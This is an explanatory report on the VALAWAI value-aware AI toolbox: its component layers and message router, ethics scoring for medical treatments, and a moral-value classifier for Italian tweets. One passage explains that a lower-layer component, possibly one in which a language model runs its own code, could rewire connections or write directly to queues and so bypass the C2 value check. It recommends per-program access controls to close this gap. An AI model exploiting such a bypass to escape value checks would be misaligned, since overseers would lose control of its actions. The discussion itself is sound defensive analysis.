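| Layer | Component | What it does | Serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | E-mail sensor | Collects e-mails from an account | General |
| C0 | E-mail actuator | Sends e-mails | General |
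| C0 | Furhat interface | Captures speech through the microphone of a Furhat robot | Robots |
| C0 | Text interface | Lets people type to a social robot | Robots |
| C0 | Patient treatment UI | Lets doctors prescribe treatments and see feedback | Medicine |
| C0 | Text preprocessing | Prepares Twitter posts for analysis | Social media |
| C0 | Topic detection model | Extracts topics from Twitter posts | Social media |
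| C1 | LLM e-mail replier | Writes answers to e-mails | General |
| C1 | LLM dialogue manager | Chooses the next response in a conversation | Robots |
| C1 | NIT protocol manager | Checks a treatment against a hospital protocol | Medicine |
| C1 | Moral-topic similarity | Rates how desirable a post is for a user | Social media |
| C2 | Alignment calculator | Scores a set of norms against a value | General |
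| C2 | Shapley calculator | Divides that score among the norms | General |
| C2 | Value compatibility calculator | Measures how well values fit together | General |
| C2 | LLM reflection | Comments on a dialogue in light of listed values | Robots |
| C2 | MFT values detection | Finds moral themes in posts about immigration | Social media |
| C2 | Treatment autonomy valuator | Scores a treatment for autonomy | Medicine |
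| C2 | Treatment beneficence valuator | Scores a treatment for beneficence | Medicine |
| C2 | Treatment justice valuator | Scores a treatment for justice | Medicine |
| C2 | Treatment nonmaleficence valuator | Scores a treatment for avoiding harm | Medicine |

Only six of the twenty components are general, and three of those handle e-mail. The LLM reflection component might be a seventh, since it takes any list of values and could probably comment on conversations outside robotics. VALAWAI expects C1 components to be less reusable than C0 components because decisions depend on context, but most of the C0 components also depend on a particular robot, website or hospital form.

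The three calculators are the only general components that deal with values. They score norms, not single messages, so someone could use them to compare two policies for answering customers but not to assess the reply to Jane.

VALAWAI's *Components* assigns all four capabilities of value-aware AI to the C2 layer, but the nine C2 components mostly assess alignment. The moral theme detector comes closest to acquiring values, but it only recognises themes in what people write about one political issue. Developers who need to find out what their users value will have to build a component for that themselves.

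### How much control C2 has in the software

The architecture gives C2 three ways to influence the other layers, and the released software supports them unevenly.

| Way to influence the system | What the software provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Change connections | The MOV enables, disables or removes a connection on request | A C2 component that makes such requests |
| Change the settings of a component | The e-mail sensor accepts a new checking interval, and the replier accepts a new instruction and new model settings | A C2 component that decides on new settings |
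| Give feedback to C1 | The MOV can route a comment like any other message | A channel on the e-mail replier that accepts comments |

Changing the replier's instruction is probably the most useful of these for e-mail. If an analyser detected repeated promises of refunds the company does not give, it could add a sentence forbidding them. Later replies would then avoid them to the extent that the model followed the instruction. The instruction is ordinary text, so users could read exactly what C2 had changed.

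VALAWAI's tutorial includes sample code for a C2 component that watches traffic and disables a connection. The code that sends the request to disable the connection is complete, but the condition for sending it is only a placeholder in a comment, `some_condition`. To fill it in, a developer must decide when behaviour conflicts with a value, which is the problem the project set out to solve.

The documentation is unclear about removal, one of the three possible requests. According to VALAWAI's *Modify topology connection*, if a connection is still enabled when the MOV marks it as deleted, the MOV "will continue to publish messages on the target channel". But the description of the web page says that removal cuts the connection. Until somebody tests this, it is safer to disable a connection before removing it.

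The MOV also does little to enforce the rule that only C2 may rewire the system. A request to change a connection contains the action and the connection's identifier, but not the sender. In the e-mail demonstration, all the components log in to RabbitMQ with the same username and password. A C1 component could therefore request a change itself, or put a message straight into the actuator's queue, bypassing the MOV, so no C2 component would get a copy.

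This matters little when one team writes every component and follows the rules, but it matters more when a developer adds a component written by a stranger or one in which a language model can run its own code. A developer who relies on C2 as a safeguard would need to use RabbitMQ's access controls to give each program its own account and limit the queues it can write to.

### Matching formats without matching meanings

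The MOV compares the structure of messages and has no information about what they mean. VALAWAI's tutorial for Java developers uses the example of a room temperature controller, which accepts a number named "value" and a unit such as Celsius. If the building also had a freezer sensor that published the same two fields, the MOV would connect it to the controller, which might then heat the room because the freezer was at −18 degrees. A room sensor whose number was named "temperature" would probably not be connected.

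Mistakes of this kind are harder to spot with values. Suppose one component scores politeness from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100. The MOV's format for describing a component's channels distinguishes whole numbers, other numbers, true-or-false answers and text, but cannot specify a range or a unit. If the MOV matches messages on that description, a score of 1 will pass from the first component to the second, although it means "perfectly polite" in the first and "extremely rude" in the second.

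Developers can avoid this by agreeing on field names and scales, as they must in any system of separate programs. Agreement matters more here because the MOV makes connections automatically and can join two components that nobody intended to join. The web page lists the connections, so a careful developer would check it after each new component registers.

### Single points of failure

The VALAWAI project admits that a central program "introduces a single point of failure". If the MOV stops, the components keep running but their messages are not delivered. Developers can spread the components over several machines, but the weakness remains because every message still passes through the MOV.

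This failure is fairly safe in the e-mail demonstration. The replies stop along with the copies to C2, so Jane would get no answer and the system would take no unsupervised action. The same failure would be worse for a robot in the middle of helping somebody.

The failure of a C2 component is less visible. If the analyser crashed, the replier and the actuator would keep working, and customers would notice no difference. A crashed program also can't send the message that unregisters it, so the MOV might still list the analyser as present. None of the documented rules makes C0 or C1 depend on a working C2 component, which is why the e-mail demonstration runs without one. Developers who want the system to stop when its value check stops would have to add that behaviour themselves.

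### ROS 2 as an alternative

VALAWAI's *Implementations* offers a second way to build the architecture, using ROS 2, a widely used open-source framework for robot software. ROS 2 programs find each other directly and exchange messages on named topics. There is no central program like the MOV whose failure would stop all the others from communicating, and ROS 2 automatically detects when a program shuts down.

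VALAWAI's *Robot Operating System (ROS2)* compares ROS 2 with the MOV function by function and concludes that ROS 2 could replace it in complex robotic applications. The paper describes ROS 2's general capabilities but doesn't identify a VALAWAI package that a developer could install. The proposed replacement also depends on redirecting topics to change connections while the system runs. ROS 2 normally applies such redirections when a program starts, so a C2 component that changes connections in a running robot would probably need extra code.

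Without a central program, C2 would also have no single point that all messages pass through. A C2 program in ROS 2 could subscribe to any topic and read its messages, but it would need a separate way to stop them.

### Licence, versions and maturity

VALAWAI distributes most components under version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv3) and permits other licences. Anyone may use and change GPLv3 software, but those who distribute a modified version must offer its source code under the same licence. A company could probably keep its own component's source code private if the component only exchanges messages with VALAWAI's, because they remain separate programs.

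Version numbers have three parts, as in MOV 1.4.0. VALAWAI guarantees compatibility only between versions that share the first number, and each component's notes list the MOV version it needs. By default, the e-mail demonstration downloads the version of each component tagged "latest". A later release might therefore break a working installation unless its owner sets specific versions in the configuration file.

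The project rates its e-mail sensor and actuator at technology readiness level 3, on a scale from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven in operation). VALAWAI's *Technology Readiness Level (TLR)* describes the sensor as a standalone proof of concept that the developers have tried only on a test mail server, and says that reaching level 4 would require robust integration into a demonstrator. This suggests that the developers don't regard the published e-mail demonstration as robust integration.

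CSIC registered a software library called ValueAlignment in December 2024. The registration shows who wrote the program and when, but not whether anyone can download it. The library has the same purpose as the toolbox's alignment calculator, but it is unclear whether the calculator uses it. Montes's package ValAlgn has a similar name and overlaps with both.

### Use outside the consortium

It is unclear whether anyone outside the consortium uses the toolbox. The installation guides and component descriptions name no outside user, but this is weak evidence, because anyone can copy open-source code without telling its authors. The rules for components seem to be written for the project's partners, since they ask for the "partner name" as the contact. But the tutorials explain in detail how to write a component in Python or Java, and they let developers without an internet domain use VALAWAI's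 in the component's name.

An outside developer could get message passing from RabbitMQ or ROS 2 without VALAWAI. The MOV adds automatic connections, a map of the system that people can edit, and copies of messages for C2 components. The copies are the most distinctive addition, but they are useful only to someone who has a program that can evaluate the messages. The toolbox supplies such programs mainly for its own three use cases.

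## Feedback to doctors on treatment decisions

Six of the toolbox's twenty components serve the hospital use case. They show doctors whether a planned treatment follows a hospital protocol and how well it fits four principles of medical ethics. Researchers at the IIIA developed the method with doctors at the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, using decisions about how intensively to treat seriously ill patients as their test case.

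### The NIT scale

Suppose that Elena, an 81-year-old with heart failure, catches pneumonia. Her doctors could move her to intensive care, treat her on an ordinary ward, or only relieve her breathlessness. Medical knowledge helps them estimate how long she would live in each case and in what condition, but it can't settle whether a few more months are worth two weeks in intensive care.

The Hospital del Mar has a scale for treatment decisions, the therapy intensity level (NIT, from its Spanish initials). According to *Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2024), a working group led by the hospital's Mortality Commission began work on the scale in 2019–2020. The group adapted a scale from the Rogers Memorial Veterans Hospital to help with ethical conflicts among patients, relatives and staff.

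| Level | What it includes | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything that may prolong survival | Nothing |
| 2A | Intensive treatment | Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) |
| 2B | Some intensive therapies, and a semi-critical unit | CPR |
| 3 | Further tests and non-invasive treatment | CPR, intensive care, semi-critical unit |
| 4 | Symptom control and palliative care | All of the above, and further tests |
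| 5 | Comfort care at the end of life | Anything meant only to extend life |

Staff agree on the level with the patient or her representative, and they can change it during her stay. Level 1 sets no limits, so the scale could apply to anyone in the hospital, but VALAWAI's *Medical Protocols* describes it as a tool for choosing end-of-life care.

In one real case from the researchers' collection, a treatment broke the protocol for a good reason. The patient was 73, very frail and chronically ill, had less than six months to live and was at level 4. A doctor inserted a catheter into the patient's abdomen to improve comfort. The procedure is rated as not useful in the record. It also did not fit level 4, so a program that only checked the rules would have reported a breach. The doctors who recorded the case judged that the procedure promoted autonomy and beneficence, controlled symptoms and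 improved quality of life, but demoted nonmaleficence, justice and cost efficiency. They also noted that the patient should have been at level 3.

### Four principles of medical ethics

The ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out the four principles in 1979, and medical schools widely teach them:

- Beneficence means acting for the patient's benefit.
- Nonmaleficence means not harming the patient, or harming her as little as possible.
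- Autonomy means respecting the patient's own informed choices.
- Justice means treating patients fairly and without discrimination, and sharing out benefits and burdens equitably.

No bioethical principle automatically outranks the others. *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles* (2024), by Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, gives the example of a seriously ill patient who needs surgery. Beneficence favours operating, but nonmaleficence counts against it because every operation carries risk and does some harm at first. If the risk is low and the benefit almost certain, the surgeon should put beneficence first.

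The researchers sort the principles into two kinds, following the bioethicist Robert Veatch. Beneficence and nonmaleficence depend on consequences, so a program can judge whether an act satisfies them by what happens to the patient. Autonomy and justice are duties, and an act that violates them is wrong even if the outcome is good.

### Scoring benefit and harm

For beneficence and nonmaleficence, the program compares the patient's condition *C* before an action *a* with her condition *C′* afterwards:

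align(*a*, ⟨*C*, *C′*⟩, *V*) = *fᵥ*(*C*, *C′*)

This does not need the simulated society that the toolbox's general alignment calculator requires. The condition consists of criteria such as frailty, expected survival, discomfort, emotional distress and the ability to wash and eat without help. If *cᵢ* and *c′ᵢ* are the values of criterion *i* before and after, the researchers propose

*fᵥ* = *Gᵥ*( Σ *gᵢ*(*cᵢ*, *c′ᵢ*) )

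where the sum runs over the criteria relevant to the value. In the simplest version, *gᵢ* is *cᵢ* − *c′ᵢ* and *Gᵥ* leaves the sum as it is. Lower numbers must then mean a better condition on every criterion, so that an improvement gives a positive score.

The action appears on the left of the first formula but not on the right, so two treatments that leave the patient in the same condition get the same score, even if one was a painful operation. If the doctor recorded the patient's condition a month later, the score would not include the harm that the researchers mention in their surgery example.

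### Scoring respect for a patient's choices

For a duty-based value, the program checks how far an action satisfies the moral norms behind it. The doctors helped to identify three norms for autonomy: staff must tell the patient what accepting or refusing a treatment would mean, unless she prefers not to know; they must respect her wishes about treatment; and nobody may pressure her. The medical team records whether each norm was kept, as 1 or 0, because a program can't easily judge this from consent forms and conversations. One suggested score is the weighted sum

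*fᵥ*(*a*) = *w*₁*n*₁ + *w*₂*n*₂ + *w*₃*n*₃

The formula is a poor fit for the idea of a duty. If each weight is one third, the score for autonomy is still 0.67 when a patient's family bullied her into an operation, as long as the staff kept the other two norms. The score also can't fall below 0 if the weights are positive, and 0 on the project's scale means that the value is unaffected. A formula such as 2*n*₁*n*₂*n*₃ − 1 would give 1 if staff kept all three norms and −1 otherwise.

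The norms also don't match the questions that the doctors answer about them. The three variables in the paper's table record whether the patient understood, whether staff informed her and whether she decided independently. None records whether staff then did what she wanted. If Elena understood everything, freely refused a breathing mask and got one anyway, all three variables could still equal 1, a perfect score for autonomy.

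The researchers have no formula for justice and had not identified any norms for it when they designed the study. They note that a program can't calculate it from one patient's data alone, because fairness depends partly on how similar patients have been treated.

### Asking doctors for the formulas

The researchers spent several months in 2023 and 2024 discussing the principles with three doctors from the Hospital del Mar. These discussions produced the list of criteria and the general form of the equations, but they were slow and reflected only three people's views. The researchers therefore designed a study in which medical professionals judge concrete cases and a program searches for formulas that reproduce their judgements.

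The study starts from 75 real cases. Five professionals examine 15 each, looking for cases where an action might promote one principle and demote another, and noting which criteria matter. The researchers then vary those criteria to generate about 150 realistic synthetic cases. They planned to recruit ten doctors and nurses for two phases:

1. Each participant sees 15 cases with the diagnosis and a proposed action, and predicts how the patient's condition will change.
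2. Each participant sees 45 other cases without the diagnosis, including a colleague's prediction of the outcome. For each principle she marks whether the action promotes it, demotes it or leaves it unaffected, or that she doesn't know.

Three people judge each case in the second phase, which gives up to 450 judgements per principle. An evolutionary algorithm, similar to the one that searched for norms in the tax game, then combines the criteria by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It looks for

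*f*\* = argmax ( Aff(*f*) − λ · Comp(*f*) )

where Aff(*f*) measures how well a formula fits the answers, Comp(*f*) counts its arithmetic operations, and λ sets the penalty for complexity. The penalty favours short formulas, which doctors can read and which are less likely to fit the answers by accident. Accidents are a real danger, since the published list has 13 criteria, each with a value before and after. Just the formulas with three variables and two operations number about 280,000, before removing duplicates.

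As printed, the search lets formulas use the participant's own answer as a variable, so a formula consisting only of that answer would fit perfectly. The researchers also suggest measuring fit by the mean absolute error, which needs a minus sign; otherwise the search will prefer formulas that fit badly. They probably meant to avoid both problems.

The design has deeper limits as well:

- The arithmetic has no operation for counting gains and losses separately. If a treatment relieves a patient's pain but makes her equally more dependent, the simple formula gives 0, though a doctor might say that it promotes beneficence and demotes nonmaleficence. The researchers mention adding maximum and minimum operators later, which would help.
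- Fitting by mean absolute error favours the majority, like the setting *p* = 1 for combining value systems. If one of the three participants who judge a case disagrees with the other two, the best single score ignores her.
- The researchers and their medical partners suspect that the diagnosis doesn't matter once the criteria are known. But participants judge the principles without seeing the diagnosis, so the study can hardly show whether it would have changed their minds. A feeding tube might seem beneficial after throat surgery and futile in late dementia, even if the criteria were the same.

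No results from this study appear to have been published. The design paper's conclusion refers to the study in the past tense but contains no data, and Osman described it as ongoing in 2025. In May 2025, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues presented the next algorithms in *Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols*, also without data.

### From single treatments to a whole protocol

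The hospital's managers could use the scores to decide when to revise a protocol. In their first paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues derive a rule's score from the action it governs. If an action promotes a value in a given context, a rule permitting it there scores positive, a rule requiring it scores at least as high, and a rule forbidding it scores negative. The signs reverse if the action demotes the value. A rule against the catheter for the 73-year-old would therefore promote nonmaleficence and justice but demote autonomy and beneficence.

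A protocol's score for a value would combine the scores of its rules, but the researchers left the method for future work. A plain average would give a rule that staff apply once a year the same weight as one they apply every morning. It would also ignore the order of events, although doctors' earlier decisions affect the choices they face later.

Osman's answer is a multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP), which she mentions in one sentence without formulas. A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of repeated choices under uncertainty. At each step a patient is in some state *s*, the doctor takes an action *a*, and the patient moves to a new state *s′* with a probability *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) that depends only on the current state and the action. Each step earns a reward. In the multi-objective version the reward is a list of numbers, one per objective, and here the objectives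 would naturally be the four principles:

**R**(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = (align for beneficence, nonmaleficence, autonomy, justice)

A protocol acts as a policy π, which assigns an action to each state. In the standard definition, its score from a starting state *s* is the expected total of the rewards:

**V**^π(*s*) = E[ Σ γᵗ **R**(*sₜ*, *aₜ*, *sₜ*₊₁) | *s*₀ = *s* ]

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. In this example, two invented protocols for patients like Elena are scored only on beneficence and nonmaleficence, with γ = 1. Half the patients need a second treatment.

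| Protocol | First treatment | Second treatment, for half of patients | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | (0.2, −0.4) | (0.6, 0) | (0.5, −0.4) |
| Ordinary ward | (0.3, −0.1) | (0.2, 0) | (0.4, −0.1) |

Intensive care is better for beneficence and the ward is better for nonmaleficence, so the model does not rank either option above the other. To produce real numbers, the hospital would need the probability of every change in a patient's condition under every treatment. The researchers had already found that much of the information they needed was not digitised or was known only to staff.

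The 2025 paper uses a simpler method that ignores the sequence of treatments. One algorithm, BAAL, uses labelled cases to learn the average score to expect for each action in each patient state. A second, BPR, discards an action if another scores higher on at least one principle and no lower on any other. The remaining actions form the Pareto front, and the user picks one. BPR then produces a protocol that makes the chosen action obligatory for patients in that state.

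The filter may not remove many actions. The researchers' list has eleven, from an X-ray to a transplant, and if the scores on the four principles were unrelated, about seven would pass on average. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues write that the resulting protocol is aligned with all the values by construction, but an action that badly harms patients still passes if it scores highest on justice.

Such a protocol could also be unreadable. The criteria in the design paper allow about 3.9 million combinations, though many are impossible in practice. BPR would produce one rule for each state it is given, whereas the NIT scale has five levels that staff can remember. BAAL can use any suitable regression method, so its output may not be a formula that a doctor can read, although readable formulas were the main attraction of the earlier study.

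### One patient in the demonstration

VALAWAI's *Patient Treatment Planner Demonstration* lets a developer try the idea on a computer with invented patients. The instructions list port 8081 for the doctor's page, but the configuration file assigns that port to RabbitMQ's management page and puts the doctor's page on 8082.

Suppose that Elena is at level 3 and her doctor is considering blood tests with antibiotics, breathing support through a mask, and a transfer to intensive care. The demonstration would go as follows:

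1. The doctor registers Elena and enters her current condition, including her NIT level.
2. She selects the three actions and enters the condition she expects Elena to be in afterwards.
3. The doctor's page, a C0 component, publishes the treatment, and the MOV passes it on to the other components.
4. The C1 component, described in VALAWAI's *NIT Protocol Manager*, checks each action against the protocol and returns ALLOW, DENY or UNKNOWN. If it follows the published levels, it allows the tests and the mask and denies intensive care.
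5. Four C2 components, one per principle, each return a score from −1 to 1 for the treatment.
6. The doctor reloads the page and sees the three verdicts above a bar chart of the four scores.

According to VALAWAI's *Patient Treatment UI*, the protocol check covers each action separately, but a value score covers the whole treatment. If the bar for nonmaleficence shows that the treatment goes against that value, the doctor can't tell whether the mask or the transfer is responsible. She would have to enter the treatment again without one of them and compare the scores.

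The scores go directly to the doctor's page, so C2 does not influence C1 here. The doctor does the reflecting and, unlike in the e-mail demonstration, can change the plan before anyone acts on it.

### Working out a score by hand

VALAWAI describes each of the four valuators in one line, without a formula. The calculation below scores beneficence using the closest published account, the formula from the study design. The four criteria and their scales are invented, and the real component may use others. Each criterion runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and the final score is the average change, so it falls between −1 and 1.

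| Criterion | Before | Expected afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discomfort | High: 1 | Medium: 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Dependence on others | Washes, eats and walks at 21–60% of full independence: 0.75 | 61–90%: 0.5 | +0.25 |
| Emotional distress | Yes: 1 | Yes: 1 | 0 |
| Expected survival | Under 12 months: 1 | Under 12 months: 1 | 0 |

The changes add up to 0.75, and dividing by four gives a beneficence score of about 0.19.

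Much of this depends on how coarse the criteria are. The researchers record survival only as less or more than 12 months. If the treatment extended Elena's life from three months to eleven, the score would not change, but extending it from eleven and a half months to twelve and a half would raise the score by 0.25. For the patients the NIT scale mainly concerns, this criterion would miss most of what doctors and families care about.

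The score also depends on the doctor's forecast. If she expected the treatment to end Elena's distress, beneficence would rise from 0.19 to 0.44. An optimistic doctor would therefore score higher than a cautious one for the same patient and treatment. BAAL would reduce this problem by learning typical outcomes from past cases, if the hospital had enough of them.

The justice score is the hardest to interpret because the component scores one patient's treatment, while the researchers hold that justice requires a comparison with other patients. Doctors should disregard that bar until someone explains its formula to them.

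### Advice or instruction

In the first paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues stress that their model measures how closely an action fits each value, not whether the action is right or wrong. The doctor weighs the values and decides. Steels similarly told DeepSync that the project is not replacing doctors.

According to VALAWAI's software documentation, however, a doctor must not carry out a denied action "under any circumstances". The software would have denied the doctor's insertion of the catheter, even though the researchers want their tool to help doctors decide when to break a protocol. In the use-case description, the system also recommends some actions and advises against others. Recommending an action requires some ranking of the values, which the first paper leaves to the doctor.

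The system's output can influence doctors even when it is presented as advice. A tired doctor may accept a favourable bar chart without checking how it was produced, and a doctor who overrides an unfavourable score may worry about having to defend the decision later. The interface would better support doctors' judgement if it showed which criteria produced each score and let them record why they disagreed.

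Clinicians helped to choose the criteria, supplied cases and co-wrote the papers, but there is no published trial in which doctors used the tool. VALAWAI describes the doctor's page as a proof of concept that simulates a hospital system and is "not intended for actual clinical use". DeepSync claims in its profile that hospitals are already using prototypes to support decisions. This claim needs better evidence, because the profile names no hospital and the 2025 paper still lists analysing the Hospital del Mar's protocols as future work. CORDIS lists a first release of the medical components, which shows that the project delivered software but not that doctors used it.

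### When the scores conflict

Suppose Elena's doctor drops the transfer to intensive care, and the screen shows 0.19 for beneficence, −0.30 for nonmaleficence and 1 for autonomy. The doctor should not add these scores, because they have no common unit. The 1 for autonomy means that staff ticked three boxes, while the 0.19 for beneficence is an average of changes in Elena's condition.

The doctor can first check the inputs. If the negative score comes from the discomfort she expects the mask to cause, she can ask a colleague whether that expectation is realistic, or try the mask for an hour. She can also enter an alternative, such as antibiotics with medicine for breathlessness, and check whether it avoids the harm while keeping most of the benefit.

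If a real conflict remains, the four-principles approach requires the doctor to weigh the benefits and harms in this case, as in the surgery example, and much of that weighing is up to Elena. She may accept an unpleasant mask to be well enough for her granddaughter's wedding, or refuse it because she has had one before. If she understands the consequences and refuses, a high beneficence score does not entitle anyone to overrule her. The published variables may miss such a refusal, so the doctor has to ask Elena even when the autonomy bar is full.

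The doctor should write down which principle she put first and why. If these notes show that twenty doctors departed from the same rule for the same reason, the hospital has grounds to change it.

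## Detecting moral values in social media posts

VALAWAI's social media team, at Sony's research laboratories in Paris and Rome, trained a classifier to detect moral values in Italian tweets about immigration. The classifier has to infer these values from the text, whereas doctors at the Hospital del Mar mark which principles a treatment promotes. The team used the classifier to study how political parties, news outlets and their readers argue.

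### Moral Foundations Theory

The team took its list of values from Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed. According to the theory, moral judgements rest on a small number of basic concerns, partly innate and partly shaped by experience and culture. Each concern has a virtue and a matching vice. The examples below paraphrase tweets that Stranisci, De Leonardis and colleagues labelled by hand for *The Expression of Moral Values in the Twitter Debate* (2021).

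| Pair | Concern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Care/harm | Looking after others and not hurting them | What matters is the person, Christian or not |
| Fairness/cheating | Equal treatment and not exploiting people | Unemployment, health and schools are apparently not emergencies |
| Loyalty/betrayal | Putting one's own group first | Will Malta send this dinghy on to Italy yet again? |
| Authority/subversion | Respect for authority and tradition | Salvini follows Orbán, who denies our constitutional values |
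| Purity/degradation | Keeping sacred things, such as the body, uncontaminated | Iran tortures political prisoners and denies them medical care |

Many readers would have put the last example under care/harm, which gives an idea of how hard the labelling is.

Surveys by Graham, Haidt and a colleague found that American liberals rely mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw more evenly on all five moral foundations. This made the theory attractive for studying polarisation, because if the two groups use different moral words, a program that counts those words could help to tell the groups apart. Stranisci and colleagues stress that the list of foundations is provisional, and some versions add a sixth pair, liberty/oppression.

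### How the classifier works

VALAWAI's *MFT Values Detection* documents the toolbox component that contains the classifier. The Sony team started from BERT, a type of language model that Google introduced in 2018 for analysing text rather than writing it. BERT turns a tweet into a list of numbers. The team attached two output layers to it:

- One layer gives a probability for each of the five pairs and for "no moral".
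- The other gives a probability for each focus: prescriptive (the tweet highlights a virtue), prohibitive (it blames misbehaviour) or no focus.

The team then adjusted the model to fit the labels on 1,724 tweets. In an invented example, a tweet complaining that smugglers get rich while Italian towns pay the bill might score 0.6 for fairness/cheating, 0.3 for loyalty/betrayal and 0.9 for a prohibitive focus.

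The documentation gives no accuracy figure for the classifier. In its 2025 talk, the Sony team calls it "very accurate", also without a number, and says that it works only on the topics in its training data. The team's study of Twitter communities, described below, refers readers to an earlier paper for the performance scores. Those scores measure agreement with the human labels, and the labellers often disagreed with one another.

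### How far the annotators agreed

Nine university students aged 22 to 27 labelled the tweets, and two researchers trained them and settled disagreements. At least three people labelled each pair of messages, which consisted of a tweet and a reply to it. Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

*κ* = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

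A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

| What the annotators labelled | Original tweets | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Moral pair | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Focus | 0.26 | 0.18 |

If two annotators would agree 30% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.32 means they agreed about 52% of the time, and a kappa of 0.17 means about 42%. One annotator used the loyalty label more than twice as often as the others.

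Replies are harder to classify partly because their meaning depends on the message they answer. When the politician Giorgia Meloni tweeted a call to defend Italy, one user replied, "defend from whom?" The reply rejects an appeal to loyalty, but a reader can only tell this from Meloni's tweet. The classifier labels each post on its own, and half of its training examples were replies.

The sample was also one-sided. Stranisci and colleagues searched for users who displayed the anti-discrimination hashtag #facciamorete in their names or profiles, kept only their replies, and then retrieved the messages they had replied to. Opponents of immigration therefore appear mainly in the messages these users were answering. The researchers also expected their young annotators to lean liberal and to favour certain foundations when interpreting messages. A classifier that matched their labels perfectly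 would have learned how a small group of students interpreted a debate sampled through one side's replies.

### Parties, reliable outlets and questionable outlets

Brugnoli, Gravino and Prevedello (2024), in *Moral Values in Social Media for Disinformation and Hate Speech Analysis*, ran the classifier on more than 175,000 tweets about immigration from 2018 to 2022. The tweets came from political parties and politicians, news outlets that independent organisations rate as reliable, and outlets they rate as questionable. The researchers also scored the tweets for toxicity, a measure of how hostile a text is.

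| Accounts | Number | Tweets | Retweets | Retweets per tweet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political entities | 37 | 22,507 | 976,033 | 43 |
| Reliable outlets | 403 | 130,398 | 362,595 | 2.8 |
| Questionable outlets | 76 | 23,033 | 345,624 | 15 |

The last column is calculated from the others. Questionable and reliable outlets both tweeted roughly 300 times per account over the five years, but each tweet from a questionable outlet got about five times as many retweets.

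Brugnoli and colleagues report statistically significant relations between moral content, unreliability, engagement and toxicity. They also found that the three kinds of account differed over time in how much moral content they produced and how toxic it was. They conclude that moral information matters for assessing news and political debate. With 175,000 tweets, however, even a difference too small to matter can be statistically significant. The findings also don't show that moral language causes engagement, since an event such as a drowning may prompt both moral language and retweets.

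### Grouping accounts by moral tweets

In a second study of the same data, Brugnoli, Gravino and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Clustering of Social Media*, tested whether moral content helps to identify political communities. They call the 516 accounts "leaders" and the people who retweet them "followers". The method has four steps:

1. Build a table *A* that records how often each follower retweeted each leader.
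2. Calculate *AᵀA*, which gives every pair of leaders a number that grows with the followers they share.
3. Divide each number by the product of the two leaders' totals, so that popular accounts don't dominate.
4. Run the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them.

They did this once with all the tweets and once with only those the classifier had labelled as moral. Using all the tweets produced something like a two-party system, plus some news outlets that belonged to neither side. Using only the moral tweets produced a finer division, which separated the far left from the left and the Five Star Movement from the right. In both cases the questionable outlets tended to end up in the same community.

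The researchers call the finer division more realistic, but they chose the communities' names after seeing the communities. The Five Star Movement governed with the right-wing League in 2018–2019 and with the centre-left Democratic Party in 2019–2021, so it is unclear where a correct map of those five years should place it.

The researchers also shuffled the accounts among the communities 10,000 times and compared the real overlap between the two maps with the overlap in the shuffled versions. This test can show that the maps are related, but not that moral content produced the finer one. Removing any large set of tweets thins out the network, and a thinner network may split into more groups. To rule this out, they would need to delete the same number of tweets at random and check whether the far left still separated from the left.

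The researchers also gave each leader and follower a "moral vector", five numbers showing how much the account's tweets or retweets lean towards each of five pairs of moral values compared with the average. Accounts on the right rarely leaned towards care/harm, and accounts on the left and in the centre rarely leaned towards loyalty or authority. The differences between the communities were extremely statistically significant. But the method itself produces some of the difference, because the researchers assigned followers to a community by whom they retweeted and then calculated their moral vectors from those retweets. Two people who retweet the same few politicians will get similar vectors even if neither retweets for moral reasons.

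The test has a technical problem because its five numbers add up to 1, which makes one of them redundant. This probably explains why the printed results include a negative *F* value, which is impossible. The part of the results that compares the communities looks plausible.

### Toxic posts and who harms whom

"Smugglers let migrants drown" and "migrants attack Italians" could both be labelled care/harm, but a reader can't tell from that label who is harming whom. In *Adversarial Behaviour in Moral Value Expression*, Prevedello, Verheyen and colleagues (2025) therefore tried semantic frames, which are templates for situations with roles to fill. A harm frame has separate roles for the perpetrator and the victim, so the two sentences produce different results.

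The researchers used English tweets from the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, which contains about 35,000 tweets on seven topics, labelled by hand for moral content. They first confirmed that the relation between a tweet's toxicity and its moral content depends on the topic. A platform therefore can't assume, for example, that posts about loyalty are more hostile than posts about care in every debate.

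Compared with the human labels, the frames had low sensitivity and high specificity. For example, if 20 of 100 tweets expressed care or harm, a method of this kind might find 6 of them and wrongly flag 2 of the other 80. Prevedello and colleagues call the method promising for detecting a user's stance on an issue. They also found that toxicity scores were distributed in the same way whether people or frames had identified the moral tweets. This is encouraging, but it shows only that the frames find tweets about as hostile as those people find, not that they find the most important ones.

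Frames let a person trace each label to the words that triggered it, which matters to this project. In an example from *That's All Folks* (2023), a paper on a similar detector, the detector labelled one sentence with both loyalty and betrayal. Loyalty came from the words "dishonest" and "national", and betrayal came from "expose". The detector also wrongly added a label for learning because of the word "course". A reader can see and correct this mistake, which is much harder with BERT. According to the Sony talk, frames also carry over to new topics, but the team's own grammar-based version so far covers frames for only a few values, so VALAWAI's toolbox contains the BERT classifier instead.

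### Scoring a post for one user

The toolbox has a second component for social media posts, which estimates how desirable a post is for a particular user. VALAWAI's *Moral-topic similarity* gives the formula:

*r* = *λ* · cos(*D*(*item*ₘ, *h*ₘ), *user*ₘ) + (1 − *λ*) · cos(*D*(*item*ₜ, *h*ₜ), *user*ₜ)

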